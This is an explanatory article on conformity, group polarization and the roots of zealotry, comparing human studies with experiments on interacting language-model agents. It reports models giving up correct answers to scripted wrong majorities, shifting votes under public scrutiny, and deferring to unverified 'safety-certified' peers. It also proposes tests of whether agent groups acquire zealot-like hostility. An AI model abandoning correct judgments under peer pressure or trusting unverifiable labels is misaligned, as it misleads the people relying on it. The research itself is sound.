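# Group polarization and conformity among interacting language-model agents

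## What do conformity and polarization mean when the members of a group are language models?

Group polarization is the tendency of people who already lean the same way on a question to hold more extreme views, on average, after discussing it. Conformity is changing one's answer or action to be closer to those of others because of what they said or did. Psychologists have studied both in the laboratory since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers now run similar experiments in which several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, exchange messages. Some of these groups converge on one view, some divide into camps, and some move together toward an extreme. The experiments also bear on zealotry, meaning commitment to a cause despite contrary evidence and a willingness to accept great sacrifice or harm to others for it. A single model seems to lack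 much of what drives zealotry in people, and it is an open question whether interacting with other models can supply it.

The psychological terms "conformity" and "polarization" need some care when applied to language models, because an experimenter observes a model's opinion only as text it produces in reply to other text.

### How an agent takes part in a discussion

In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory of past messages, and a turn to speak or act. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. It takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of a word. A program draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In the usual experiment, the weights stay the same while the agents talk. Four agents may well be four calls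 to one model, in which case the only lasting difference between them is the text that the experimenter's program gives the model on each call.

That text is the agent's context. It usually contains a persona (a description of the character the model plays), a memory (earlier messages, in full or summarized), the task with its rating scale, and whatever the other agents have just written. The program assembles a context for the first agent, adds its reply to the transcript, includes that reply in the second agent's context, and so on for each agent. The agents in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) read earlier posts this way, as in a forum thread. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) give each agent a profile, a description of its world, and whatever it can observe there. To test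 a behavioral rule, they add one sentence to every profile and compare the result with a run without it.

An agent's "opinion" is whatever it reports when asked. The report varies from one draw to the next, and it can vary a good deal with phrasing. Liu and colleagues measured this in a public-goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a shared pot. A sentence telling agents to contribute about what they expected from the others raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12.0 percentage points when it came at the end of the agent's profile. The increase was 7.9 points smaller when the same sentence came near the beginning. The researchers also tested twenty-six equivalent wordings of another rule, a dislike of ending up with less than the others, and half of them moved contributions in the direction opposite to the one predicted. A finding about how agents with a certain attitude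 behave therefore depends partly on how the prompt words that attitude and where it places it.

A discussion among language-model agents changes only the text they are given. If the experimenter deletes the transcript and asks again, the model answers as it did before the discussion. Unlike a person, an agent retains the discussion afterward only if the program copies it into the agent's next context.

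### Convergence, group polarization and opinion splitting

Suppose four members rate a proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), and begin at 0, +1, +1 and +2. The mean rating is +1, and the spread is 0.71, measured as the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). The table also gives the average distance of the ratings from 0, the neutral point, ignoring the sign.

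| | Ratings | Mean | Spread | Average distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0, +1, +1, +2 | +1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Convergence | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group polarization | +1, +2, +2, +3 | +2 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Opinion splitting | −1, −1, +3, +3 | +1 | 2.00 | 2 |

In convergence, the spread of opinions collapses and the mean stays the same. In group polarization, the mean moves further in the direction it already leaned, whatever happens to the spread. In opinion splitting, two opposed camps form and the spread grows, but the mean may not move. Real groups often combine these patterns, for instance when all members settle on +2.

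Both of the last two outcomes are called "polarization". Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), in *Group-Induced Extremization*, noted that psychologists used the word in a specialized sense, and called the division of a community "bi-polarization". This ambiguity can also affect measurements. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* scores polarization as the average distance from neutral, which can range from 0 to 2, and treats a rise from 0.83 to 1.53 as a meaningful shift toward extreme stances. The rise does show such a shift, but the last column of the table gives the same figure for a group that moved together and for one that split in two, so the score needs to be reported with the mean.

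Under a stricter definition in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019), a group polarizes if all its members start on one side of the neutral point and the group's mean then moves further from that point. Gabbay also points out that in most mathematical models of opinion change, members move toward one another, and the mean stays the same if everyone has equal influence. Plain averaging therefore makes opinions converge without shifting the mean, so a shift needs a further explanation.

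One such explanation is conformity itself. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. The member at −2 gives in and moves to 0, and nobody else moves. The group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which counts as a shift toward the extreme, although the members' average distance from neutral has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0 and nobody's view has become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues thought much of the published evidence on people was of minorities joining majorities in this way. There is reason to suspect the same of agents, particularly when a paper reports only group averages.

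Conformity is harder to identify from a table of ratings, because an agent conforms only if the other agents influence its answer. Two copies of one model will often give the same answer without reading each other's messages, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. The experimenter needs to compare the agent's answers with and without the others' messages.

### What happens in groups of people

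Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s remain the standard test of conformity. A participant sat among six to eight confederates posing as participants, and everyone judged aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. On the critical trials the confederates named a wrong line, as Asch had instructed. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 real participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. Its own replication in Bern, with 210 participants, found 33%. The rate fell to 25% when correct answers earned money, and it was 38% for political opinions, where no answer is correct. About two-thirds of the answers on Asch's critical trials were independent, and a notable minority of participants never gave in, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, which criticizes textbooks' tendency to present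 the results as a story of surrender.

Research on group polarization began in 1961, when James Stoner had groups advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one. Individuals favored more risk after the discussion than before it. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) summarizes later work showing that this "risky shift" was a special case, since groups that lean toward caution become more cautious. Brauer and colleagues count more than 200 studies in which discussion made attitudes more extreme, so long as the members began with the same inclination.

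Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the effect to political attitudes in 1969, using a design that Liu and colleagues have since repeated with agents. French students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, discussed each statement until their group agreed on a rating, and then rated it again alone. Lamm and colleagues list mean ratings that rose from 0.90 to 1.18 for de Gaulle and fell from −0.61 to −1.09 for Americans. The shifts persisted in the later private ratings, though each was less than half a point.

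*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a less artificial experiment, in which 63 citizens of Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They met in separate groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, and opinion within the groups became more uniform, even in anonymous statements. Each city's groups polarized in the psychologists' sense, and the two cities' views moved further apart, which shows how group polarization within separate groups can contribute to opinion splitting in the wider population. Sunstein (2009), who dates the experiment to 2005, connects such results to terrorism, arguing that enclaves of like-minded people are often a breeding ground for extreme movements. However, *The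 Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites recent work in which like-minded groups moved toward moderation when the discussion had suitable structure.

### Three explanations, and what they predict for copies of one model

The best-supported explanation of group polarization is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Each person knows only some of the possible arguments on either side of an issue, and people who lean one way mostly voice arguments for that side. In one experiment that Lamm and colleagues review, 76% of the arguments favored the initially dominant side. People also shift when they read new arguments without learning where anyone else stands. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* even argues that the exchange of arguments is an adequate explanation by itself.

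Agents with the same weights have learned from the same training data. If groups polarize because their members hear arguments that are new to them, a group of these agents should polarize less than a group of people, and should polarize more when the agents hold different documents, play different personas or run on different models. This prediction is weaker than it seems, because an argument that a model could have produced but didn't is absent from its context, and may change its answer just as a new fact would once another agent writes it down. Random sampling alone can give four copies of a model four different opening arguments.

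Social comparison is the second explanation. People like to be slightly ahead of the average in the direction their group admires. When they find that the others agree with them more than they had supposed, they take a more extreme position to stay ahead, and because everyone does this, the average shifts. People shift even when they see only the others' ratings and have no discussion, which supports this explanation. A model has no obvious reason to want admiration, though it has learned from the writing of people who do. Researchers could test this explanation in models by showing agents only each other's ratings. The result would support social comparison only if the agents moved past the group's average, since moving to the average is conformity.

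The two accounts make different predictions about an evenly divided group. Argument exchange predicts that the halves will move closer together, since each now hears the other side's reasons, while social comparison predicts that each half will harden its position. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the halves moved toward each other by much more than like-minded groups usually move away from the center. The argument account makes the same prediction for agents with shared weights, so it would be evidence against that account if the halves of a divided group hardened instead.

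According to self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as belonging to a group conform to what they take to be its typical position, which they define by contrast with other groups. *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference* (Hogg, Turner and Davidson, 1990) derived the prediction that a group facing a risk-loving rival should move toward caution, which the other accounts do not predict. Earlier evidence gave weak support to the idea that rivals matter. When students had to guess what a rival school thought of theirs, their group's opinion of their own school shifted further, but Lamm and colleagues note that the difference disappeared once the students answered individually. For copies of one model, membership exists only as words in the context. The theory then predicts no shift without a rival in the text, a shift away from the rival when there is one, and the opposite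 shift when the experimenter swaps the labels. Such a clean test is rarely possible with human groups, because their members differ in more than the label.

Repeating one's own view can also make it more extreme. Brauer and colleagues varied how many times 140 students stated their view on an issue, from zero to six, independently of how often they heard others' views, and found that repetition alone had this effect. An agent's earlier statements stay in its context and could do something similar, which a control run with no partner would reveal.

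The standard theories also failed to predict the results of one experiment. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) had groups of three discuss bets on American football games, with all three members backing the same team. Argument exchange and social comparison both imply that stakes should rise whichever team a group backs, but only groups backing the favorite raised theirs. They propose that two members whose arguments are close together form a majority and the third joins them, and that for some questions the close pair tends to be the more extreme one. This mechanism requires only a readiness to join majorities, not new arguments or a wish to look good, so it could work even among agents that share the same weights.

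All copies of a model share a prior leaning, the position the model tends toward before any other agent has spoken. This is a complication the psychologists did not face. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites a finding by Cau and colleagues that populations of uniform agents converge whatever views they start with, and reports that varied personalities and a network structure can prevent this. If the four members from the table run on a model that leans toward +2, and their assigned positions influence them less as the transcript grows, all four will move toward +2, and the record will look exactly like group polarization. If the model's leaning is 0, the same kind of shift will look like moderation. An experimenter can distinguish the effect of the model's leaning from a group effect by starting the group on the side opposite to that leaning and seeing which way it moves.

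## What turns conviction into zealotry in people, and what might a single model lack?

A group whose average rating moves from +1 to +2 has become more extreme but is still far from zealotry. Many people hold extreme views all their lives without acting on them. Fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit violence for them, according to *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021). Psychologists therefore look for mediators, such as anger or group identity, through which conviction leads to extreme action.

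Most of this research concerns political and religious violence, which is only one form of zealotry. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) points out that the same devotion can serve peaceful causes, citing Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples.

### Conviction alone explains little

Convictions differ in kind as well as strength. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term "moral conviction" for an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. Many people feel this way about abortion or animal welfare and do no more than vote. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, whose model Wolfowicz and colleagues adopt, picture radical opinion as a pyramid, with sympathizers at the bottom, people who justify violence above them, and a few who feel personally obliged to act at the top. Even most of those few never do anything violent. There is a similar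 gap for self-sacrifice. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014) note in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* that most people see moral virtue in giving one's life to save others, but few endorse doing it.

A meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues pools the results of 127 studies from democratic countries. It separates radical attitudes (thinking that violence for a cause is justified), radical intentions (being willing to take part) and radical behavior. Attitudes correlate with intentions at 0.48 and with behavior at 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that attitudes account for about 23% of the variation in intentions and 9% of the variation in behavior.

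The table gives their pooled correlations for the mediators most relevant here, with two ordinary predictors of crime for comparison. A dash means they report no estimate.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fusion (feeling one with the group) | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.52 | – |
| Ordinary group identity | 0.07 | 0.25 | – |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 (not significant) |
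| Threat to the group's survival | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |
| Threat to the group's position | 0.31 | 0.29 | – |
| Search for significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
| Moral neutralization (justifying wrongdoing) | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| Deviant peers | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |

The dashes in the last column mark a serious gap. This meta-analysis has evidence that psychologists' favorite mediators predict what people say they would do, but almost no evidence that they predict what people did. The best predictors of actual violence are the ones criminologists already use for ordinary crime. Because 186 of the 206 samples measured everything at one time, the correlations can't show whether the predictors came before the outcomes.

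### Identity fusion

Identity fusion has the highest correlation with radical intentions in the table, though it rests on only three estimates from 650 people. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their collaborators developed the idea. A fused person feels a visceral oneness with a group while keeping an active personal self. Ordinary identification, by contrast, depends on context and is "switched off" when people think of themselves as individuals, as *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities* explains. According to *Fusing concept to theory*, fused people take threats to the group personally, which motivates them to sacrifice themselves to protect other members.

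In the usual measure, participants see pairs of circles, a small circle for themselves and a large one for the group, overlapping to different degrees. Those who choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused.

Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2010), in *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, combined this measure with the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley. More than 500 students in Spain answered online, and 38% of them were fused with their country. Of these, 75% said they would jump to their deaths to save five fellow Spaniards, according to Life & Letters (2010), a University of Texas publication. In later experiments in the paper, fused Spaniards said they would also die for other Europeans but not for Americans. They also endorsed pushing aside a compatriot who was about to give his life to kill several terrorists, so that they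 could do it themselves. Participants only answered hypothetical questions, so the result shows that the circles predict striking answers, which a language model can also give.

Shared suffering is the best-studied cause of identity fusion. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* found this link in military veterans, football fans and martial artists, among others. Suffering seems to lead to fusion partly because people reflect on it afterward, according to *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection*.

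Fusion may not last. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 Spaniards in six yearly waves, with different people each time. Average fusion with Spain, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. By 2022 it had fallen to 2.21. Surveys in Ukraine found a similar rise one month after the war began and a fall by eight months later, although the war had not ended. In a separate experiment, reminding Spaniards of the pandemic raised their fusion, so a few words of context can change people's scores too.

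Contact with fellow members may also matter. In *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, which recruited campaigners at demonstrations, over 70% of participants were fused with their group, compared with 41% in an earlier study by Swann's team. Those who had belonged longer were more willing to die for the group and to use political violence. This fits the idea that time among activists builds commitment, but less committed members may have already left the group.

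### Sacred values and devoted actors

The anthropologist Scott Atran adds a second factor, sacred values, which he defines as values that people refuse to trade for material gain, whatever the costs or consequences. God's commandments and democracy can both be sacred values. Atran calls people who are fused with a group and also hold its cause sacred "devoted actors", and he argues that this combination produces the greatest readiness for sacrifice.

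His group tested this in two Moroccan neighborhoods with a history of recruitment to militant jihad. Only residents who were both fused with a family-like group of comrades and committed to Islamic law as a sacred value scored above the midpoint on willingness to make major sacrifices. About a third of the sample met both conditions. In a large Spanish sample, 12% qualified as devoted actors for democracy, and only after the researchers reminded them of terrorist threats.

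When a dispute involves sacred values, adding money to a peace offer tends to increase support for violence against the deal. To check that a refusal is real, Atran and his collaborators have offered people cash, for instance to write anonymously that they don't believe in God and then burn the paper. They also report that far-right partisans disregarded fact-checks when sharing misinformation about sacred values. Other researchers doubt that such values are absolute, since people give them up when, for example, many lives are at stake. Atran replies that these doubts come mostly from studies of American students, and that fighters on battlefields behave differently.

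The most relevant study for agents examined what happens to prisoners' commitment when their group is no longer around. In *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2022) interviewed inmates in 35 Spanish prisons and analyzed the answers of 57 jihadists, 79 members of Latino gangs, 94 other Muslim prisoners and 47 members of local criminal bands. Each man rated his fusion with his main group and his main value, both as he remembered it from before prison and at the time of the interview, on average 56 months after sentencing. Gang members reported a steep fall in fusion with their gang, while jihadists reported no change. The difference between the four groups was large by the usual conventions (a partial eta squared of 0.19, meaning that it accounts for about 19% of the variation left after other effects). For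 fusion with values, partial eta squared was 0.12. Jihadists were also the only prisoners more willing to make sacrifices for their value than for their group.

I would expect a skeptic to object to the choice of groups, and the objection is a good one.

The jihadists rated their fusion with "Muslims", a worldwide community with members in every prison, while the gang members rated their fusion with the gang itself. Muslim prisoners with no link to jihad even became more fused with their group. The evidence on values is better, since jihadists were more strongly fused with their religion than other Muslim prisoners were. The sacrifices were again hypothetical, such as giving up prison income or contact with family.

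### Anger, threat and the search for significance

People can be angry on behalf of their group without having suffered anything themselves, and they can fear for its survival while they are personally safe. Most accounts of radicalization include both reactions. In the table, anger correlates much more strongly with intentions than with attitudes, as would be expected if anger turns opinion into readiness to act. Threat correlates at least as strongly with attitudes as with intentions.

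Arie Kruglanski's theory starts from the individual's need to feel that they matter. When humiliation or failure takes that feeling away, people may restore it by showing commitment to a value that others admire, including through violence for a cause. The idea is plausible and would explain why some recruits seem to care little about doctrine, but correlations of 0.14 and 0.11 are weak support.

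These mediators overlap a good deal, so Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, made the twelve strongest correlates from the meta-analysis compete. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and estimated how much each factor added once the others were in the calculation. Three stood out:

- moral neutralization, with a coefficient of 0.42
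- obsessive passion, a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person (0.29)
- perceived discrimination (0.24)

Fusion and anger added less. Among 80 jailed jihadists, the first two factors again did best and perceived discrimination hardly counted.

This doesn't rule out fusion or anger as causes. If fusion leads to obsessive passion and obsessive passion leads to violence, fusion will look weak in any analysis that includes both fusion and obsessive passion. The anger questions were about personal temper, such as being infuriated by a poor evaluation after good work, rather than anger on behalf of the group. Most of the samples outside Muslim-majority countries consisted of supporters of a governing party, who probably included few people ready to die for a cause. Still, the strong result for moral neutralization matters for language models because moral neutralization consists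 largely of arguments.

### What a single model seems to lack

A single model arguably lacks each of these mediators of zealotry. Shared pain builds fusion, but a model has no body to feel pain. Threats to survival frighten people because they can die, whereas a model that chooses to jump in front of the trolley loses nothing and can still answer the next question. Fusion also involves bonds with particular people, and a model answering alone has no comrades, only whatever group its context mentions. People reflect on their experiences, sometimes for years, while a model keeps nothing of a conversation except saved text. A model also has no obvious need to matter to anyone.

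On this view, a model can write a zealot's speech, but it would sacrifice nothing by keeping the commitment and could easily drop it. The argument is reasonable, but it only covers how people become zealots, and a model might acquire a similar disposition some other way. Training changes a model's weights, and those changes persist even after every conversation has been deleted. An agent can also harm others without suffering itself, and it can produce a justification for violence, the strongest factor in the forty-country comparison, without a body or a childhood.

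### Group bias in models that are asked alone

There is direct evidence that models absorb at least the language of group loyalty. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write about 2,000 sentences each, beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a second program to classify their tone. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, the figures were 68% and 69%. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally showed less bias. In comparisons of matched models, though, this training reduced hostility toward "them" but not warmth toward "us".

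The researchers then fine-tuned several small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, which raised the two figures from 86% and 82% to 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed both the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, one model's bias fell to about its original level or below. This is the best evidence against the argument from memory, since the hostility was in the weights and would appear in every new conversation.

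It is less clear that any of this amounts to loyalty. One model's "We are" sentence described a group of talented young people on their way up, but the "we" belonged to an imagined speaker, and the model had no stake in the group's success. The models are also old, with GPT-4 among the most advanced, and most of the tests involved no choice with consequences.

A persona produces a stronger effect. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, asked three models to rate statements about individualism and collectivism from 1 to 9, with and without an instruction to be a person who cares far more about one of the two. With the persona, the models agreed somewhat more with their own side's values and disagreed much more with the other side's, and the second change was on average three times as large. Some of that difference could come from the scale, if the models already agreed with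 their own side and had little room to move up. In the political version of the test, an opposing persona brought ChatGPT's existing lean close to neutral. This kind of identity resembles ordinary identification more than fusion, because a one-sentence instruction can create or cancel it.

We can't tell from a model's text whether anything inside the model has the effects that anger has in a person. Interpretability research, which examines the numbers a model computes while it produces text, offers a way to test this. Researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text involves anger, then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's decisions change. Finding the pattern would show only that the model represents anger, which it must do to write a convincing quarrel. If the decisions change, the pattern has some of anger's effects, but this would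 not show that the model feels anything. For group-based anger, the pattern would also have to respond more to an injury to the agent's own group than to the same injury to strangers.

### Five tests of whether interaction supplies a mediator

If agents in an experiment talk to one another and end up sounding like a militant cell, five tests can help establish whether the interaction has given them one of the factors that turn conviction into zealotry or only the vocabulary of zealots.

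1. The mediator is weak in the agent alone. The experimenter puts the same questions to the same model, with the same persona, before it has met any peers. If it is already hostile to outsiders, the group may still be dangerous, but interaction isn't the source of the hostility.

2. It arises from interaction and not from the prompt. A persona can create hostility without any conversation, as Dong and colleagues found, and so might a sentence announcing that a rival group is about to attack. The control agent should therefore receive the same persona and the same news, plus a text of similar length that does not come from peers.

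3. It changes costly action as well as words. An agent can't give its life, but it can give up points, resources or success at its assigned task, and it can harm other agents. The experimenter can raise the price step by step, much as Atran's group offered people money to betray a sacred value.

4. It lasts once the peers are gone. Deleting the transcript would make this test pointless, since the effect would disappear with it. A fairer version lets the agent keep its memory, removes the peers, and gives it unrelated work before measuring again. People don't always pass this test either, as the gang members in Spanish prisons show.

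5. It resists contrary evidence. The agent sees evidence that changes the same model's mind when it has had no contact with the group. It should hold out longer on the group's cause than on a neutral question, because a model that ignores evidence on every subject is merely stubborn.

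## Do agents give in to a majority?

Most tests of conformity in language models follow Asch's design. A model first answers a question alone. The experimenter then asks it again in a fresh context that lists the same wrong answer from several peers. The model has conformed if it was right alone but now repeats the peers' answer. The experimenter usually writes the peers' answers in advance instead of running other models. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that this makes no difference to the tested model, because a live agent's answer would also reach it as text. However, scripted answers can't show how live peers would have reacted.

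### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a widely cited version of the test, in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. They gave its 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions to eleven models. Six scripted peers answer first and the tested model answers last. In the Wrong Guidance condition, there is a single round and the peers answer incorrectly. In the Trust condition, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the final one wrong. In the Doubt condition, they get the earlier questions wrong and the final one right. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

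The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone and then got wrong with peers present. The table lists this rate for the largest model of each series.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
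| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In the Doubt column, the peers' final answer is correct, so a model that gets the question wrong has rejected their answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity because the peers' record swayed the model, but conformity usually means moving toward the others, and this is closer to the opposite.

In BenchForm's Doubt condition, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three, and most of the drop came when the first peer disagreed with the others. These results show that a divided group swayed the model much less than a unanimous one, but they don't show that the model became better at resisting a false majority.

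When one of the six peers dissented, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate unexpectedly rose from 30.0% to 39.9%, and Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse. They assign the result to the Trust condition, but 30.0% is the model's Doubt rate in their tables, so it is unclear whether the model followed a false majority more often or rejected a correct one more often.

They also asked two of the models to explain 514 answers that had changed under the peers' influence. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260, so asking an agent why it changed its answer is evidently a poor way to measure conformity.

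### When a majority is worth following

A conformity rate doesn't show whether the model should have kept its own answer. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they want to fit in or avoid conflict. Informational conformity is often sensible.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent is 70% sure of its own. Six peers, each right 70% of the time, all give the other answer. The agent's starting odds are 7 to 3 in its favor. If the agent is right, each peer had a 30% chance of disagreeing with it, and if it is wrong, each had a 70% chance. Every independent disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 3/7, and after six of them the odds are

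7/3 × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)⁵ ≈ 0.0145

which is a probability of about 1.4%. The agent should give in almost every time.

If the six peers are copies that always err together, the other five are certain to disagree once the first has, so the six count as one vote. The odds that the agent is right become 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, and it should be 50% sure of its answer.

Most real groups fall somewhere between these cases, but even a little doubt about independence matters. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the six are copies and a 90% chance that they are independent, it should be about 29% sure of its own answer, compared with 1.4% if it were certain they were independent. The unanimity itself suggests copying, because copies always agree, while six independent peers of this quality would all agree only 12% of the time.

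The peers in these tests are wrong by design, but the model isn't told this, and the prompt rarely includes how reliable they are or whether they worked separately. A model that weighs evidence well could therefore conform often and score worse than a model that reasons poorly but rarely changes its answer. Agents that share the same weights are likely to make overlapping errors, so their unanimous agreement deserves much less trust than that of independent peers.

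### Models yield most where they are least sure

If models treat their peers' answers as evidence, they should give way mainly on questions they are unsure about. The most recent test of leading models fits this well. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked a few questions a hundred times each, whereas earlier researchers asked many questions once, and this gave them a distribution of answers to compare.

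The task was to fill a blank in one of ten sentences, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times. It then chose among four words, again 100 times, alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked a particular word. That word was whichever of two candidates the model had chosen less often when alone.

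When the peers backed a word that the model itself sometimes wrote, the share of trials in which it chose that word rose by 22 percentage points with one peer and 49 points with ten. When the choice was between the model's favorite word and one it had never written, ten peers backing the unused word raised its share by 30 points if it was a near-synonym, 24 points if it kept only some of the sense, and zero if it changed the sentence's meaning. Going from five peers to ten made a difference of less than 3 points. With ten peers backing a word that the model sometimes wrote, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the most (73 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 the least (33 points).

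Words with the wrong meaning are the closest match to Asch's wrong lines, and these models never gave in on them, though many of Asch's participants gave in on the lines. Elsewhere, the models could easily go along because either word made a reasonable sentence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, and ten sentences of one type are limited evidence, but groups that talk for many rounds would be a natural place to test it.

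Soffer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 12 smaller open-weight models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's line-comparison test to university-level questions, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. After seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. Llama-3.2-3B did so 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

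Each model conformed most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest. Size seems to matter mainly because bigger models can do more of the tasks. Size correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.95) but had no statistically significant relation to conformity. Earlier results from BenchForm fit this explanation. Weng and colleagues measured an independence rate, the share of questions a model gets right alone and also under both Trust and Doubt, which rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion version.

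On hard questions, a weak model may pass the filter by guessing the correct option from four. If it then changes its answer, it is abandoning a guess rather than a judgment. This probably explains some of the high conformity rates for small models.

### Pressure without information

A test for normative conformity has to add social pressure to the prompt without adding evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this by having agents vote on a question with no right answer, whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave each agent a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. It also included a sentence stating either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see the agent's name and vote.

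Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the vote was public, although this has no bearing on which fruit is better. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but switched much more often when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the prompt changes, including being told that its colleagues had inspected the room.

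The design is clever, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but for five of the six models they set the randomness at or near zero, so the repeats are nearly copies of one answer. Choosing a fruit is also a trivial decision. They also found that, in the early layers of one model, the sentence about a public vote and the sentence about better-informed colleagues shifted its internal activity in different directions. This is suggestive, but two sentences about different things would probably do that anyway.

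Group labels give better evidence. Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and labeled each of its seven peers Blue or Green. The model adopted the peers' wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from its own color and 4.2% when it came from the other, although the colors were arbitrary and the wrong answers were the same. Swapping the colors changed the results by less than one percentage point. The table compares the rates for all three kinds of label with the 13.3% rate for peers with no label.

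| Label | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The larger effect is that agents conform less to outsiders, except when the outsiders are human. To explain this exception, Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that models may already assume unlabeled participants in a study are human. The labels affect models less than they affect people. The 1990 experiment on which they based their study found 58% conformity with the participants' own group and 8% with the other.

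A more consequential label had a larger effect. Conformity rose to 23.5% when the prompt described both the model and its wrong peers as safety-certified, and to 35.8% when one of the seven peers instead gave the correct answer but lacked the certificate. A certificate might be some evidence of reliability, but safety training is very weak evidence that an agent can answer a chemistry question, and the model could not check the claim.

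### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that a thousand AI agents had started to agree with one another. The reports were about *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), a preprint that *Science Advances* published in 2026. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no instruction to agree.

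Let m be the share of agents backing the first option minus the share backing the second, so that a split of 60% to 40% gives m = 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

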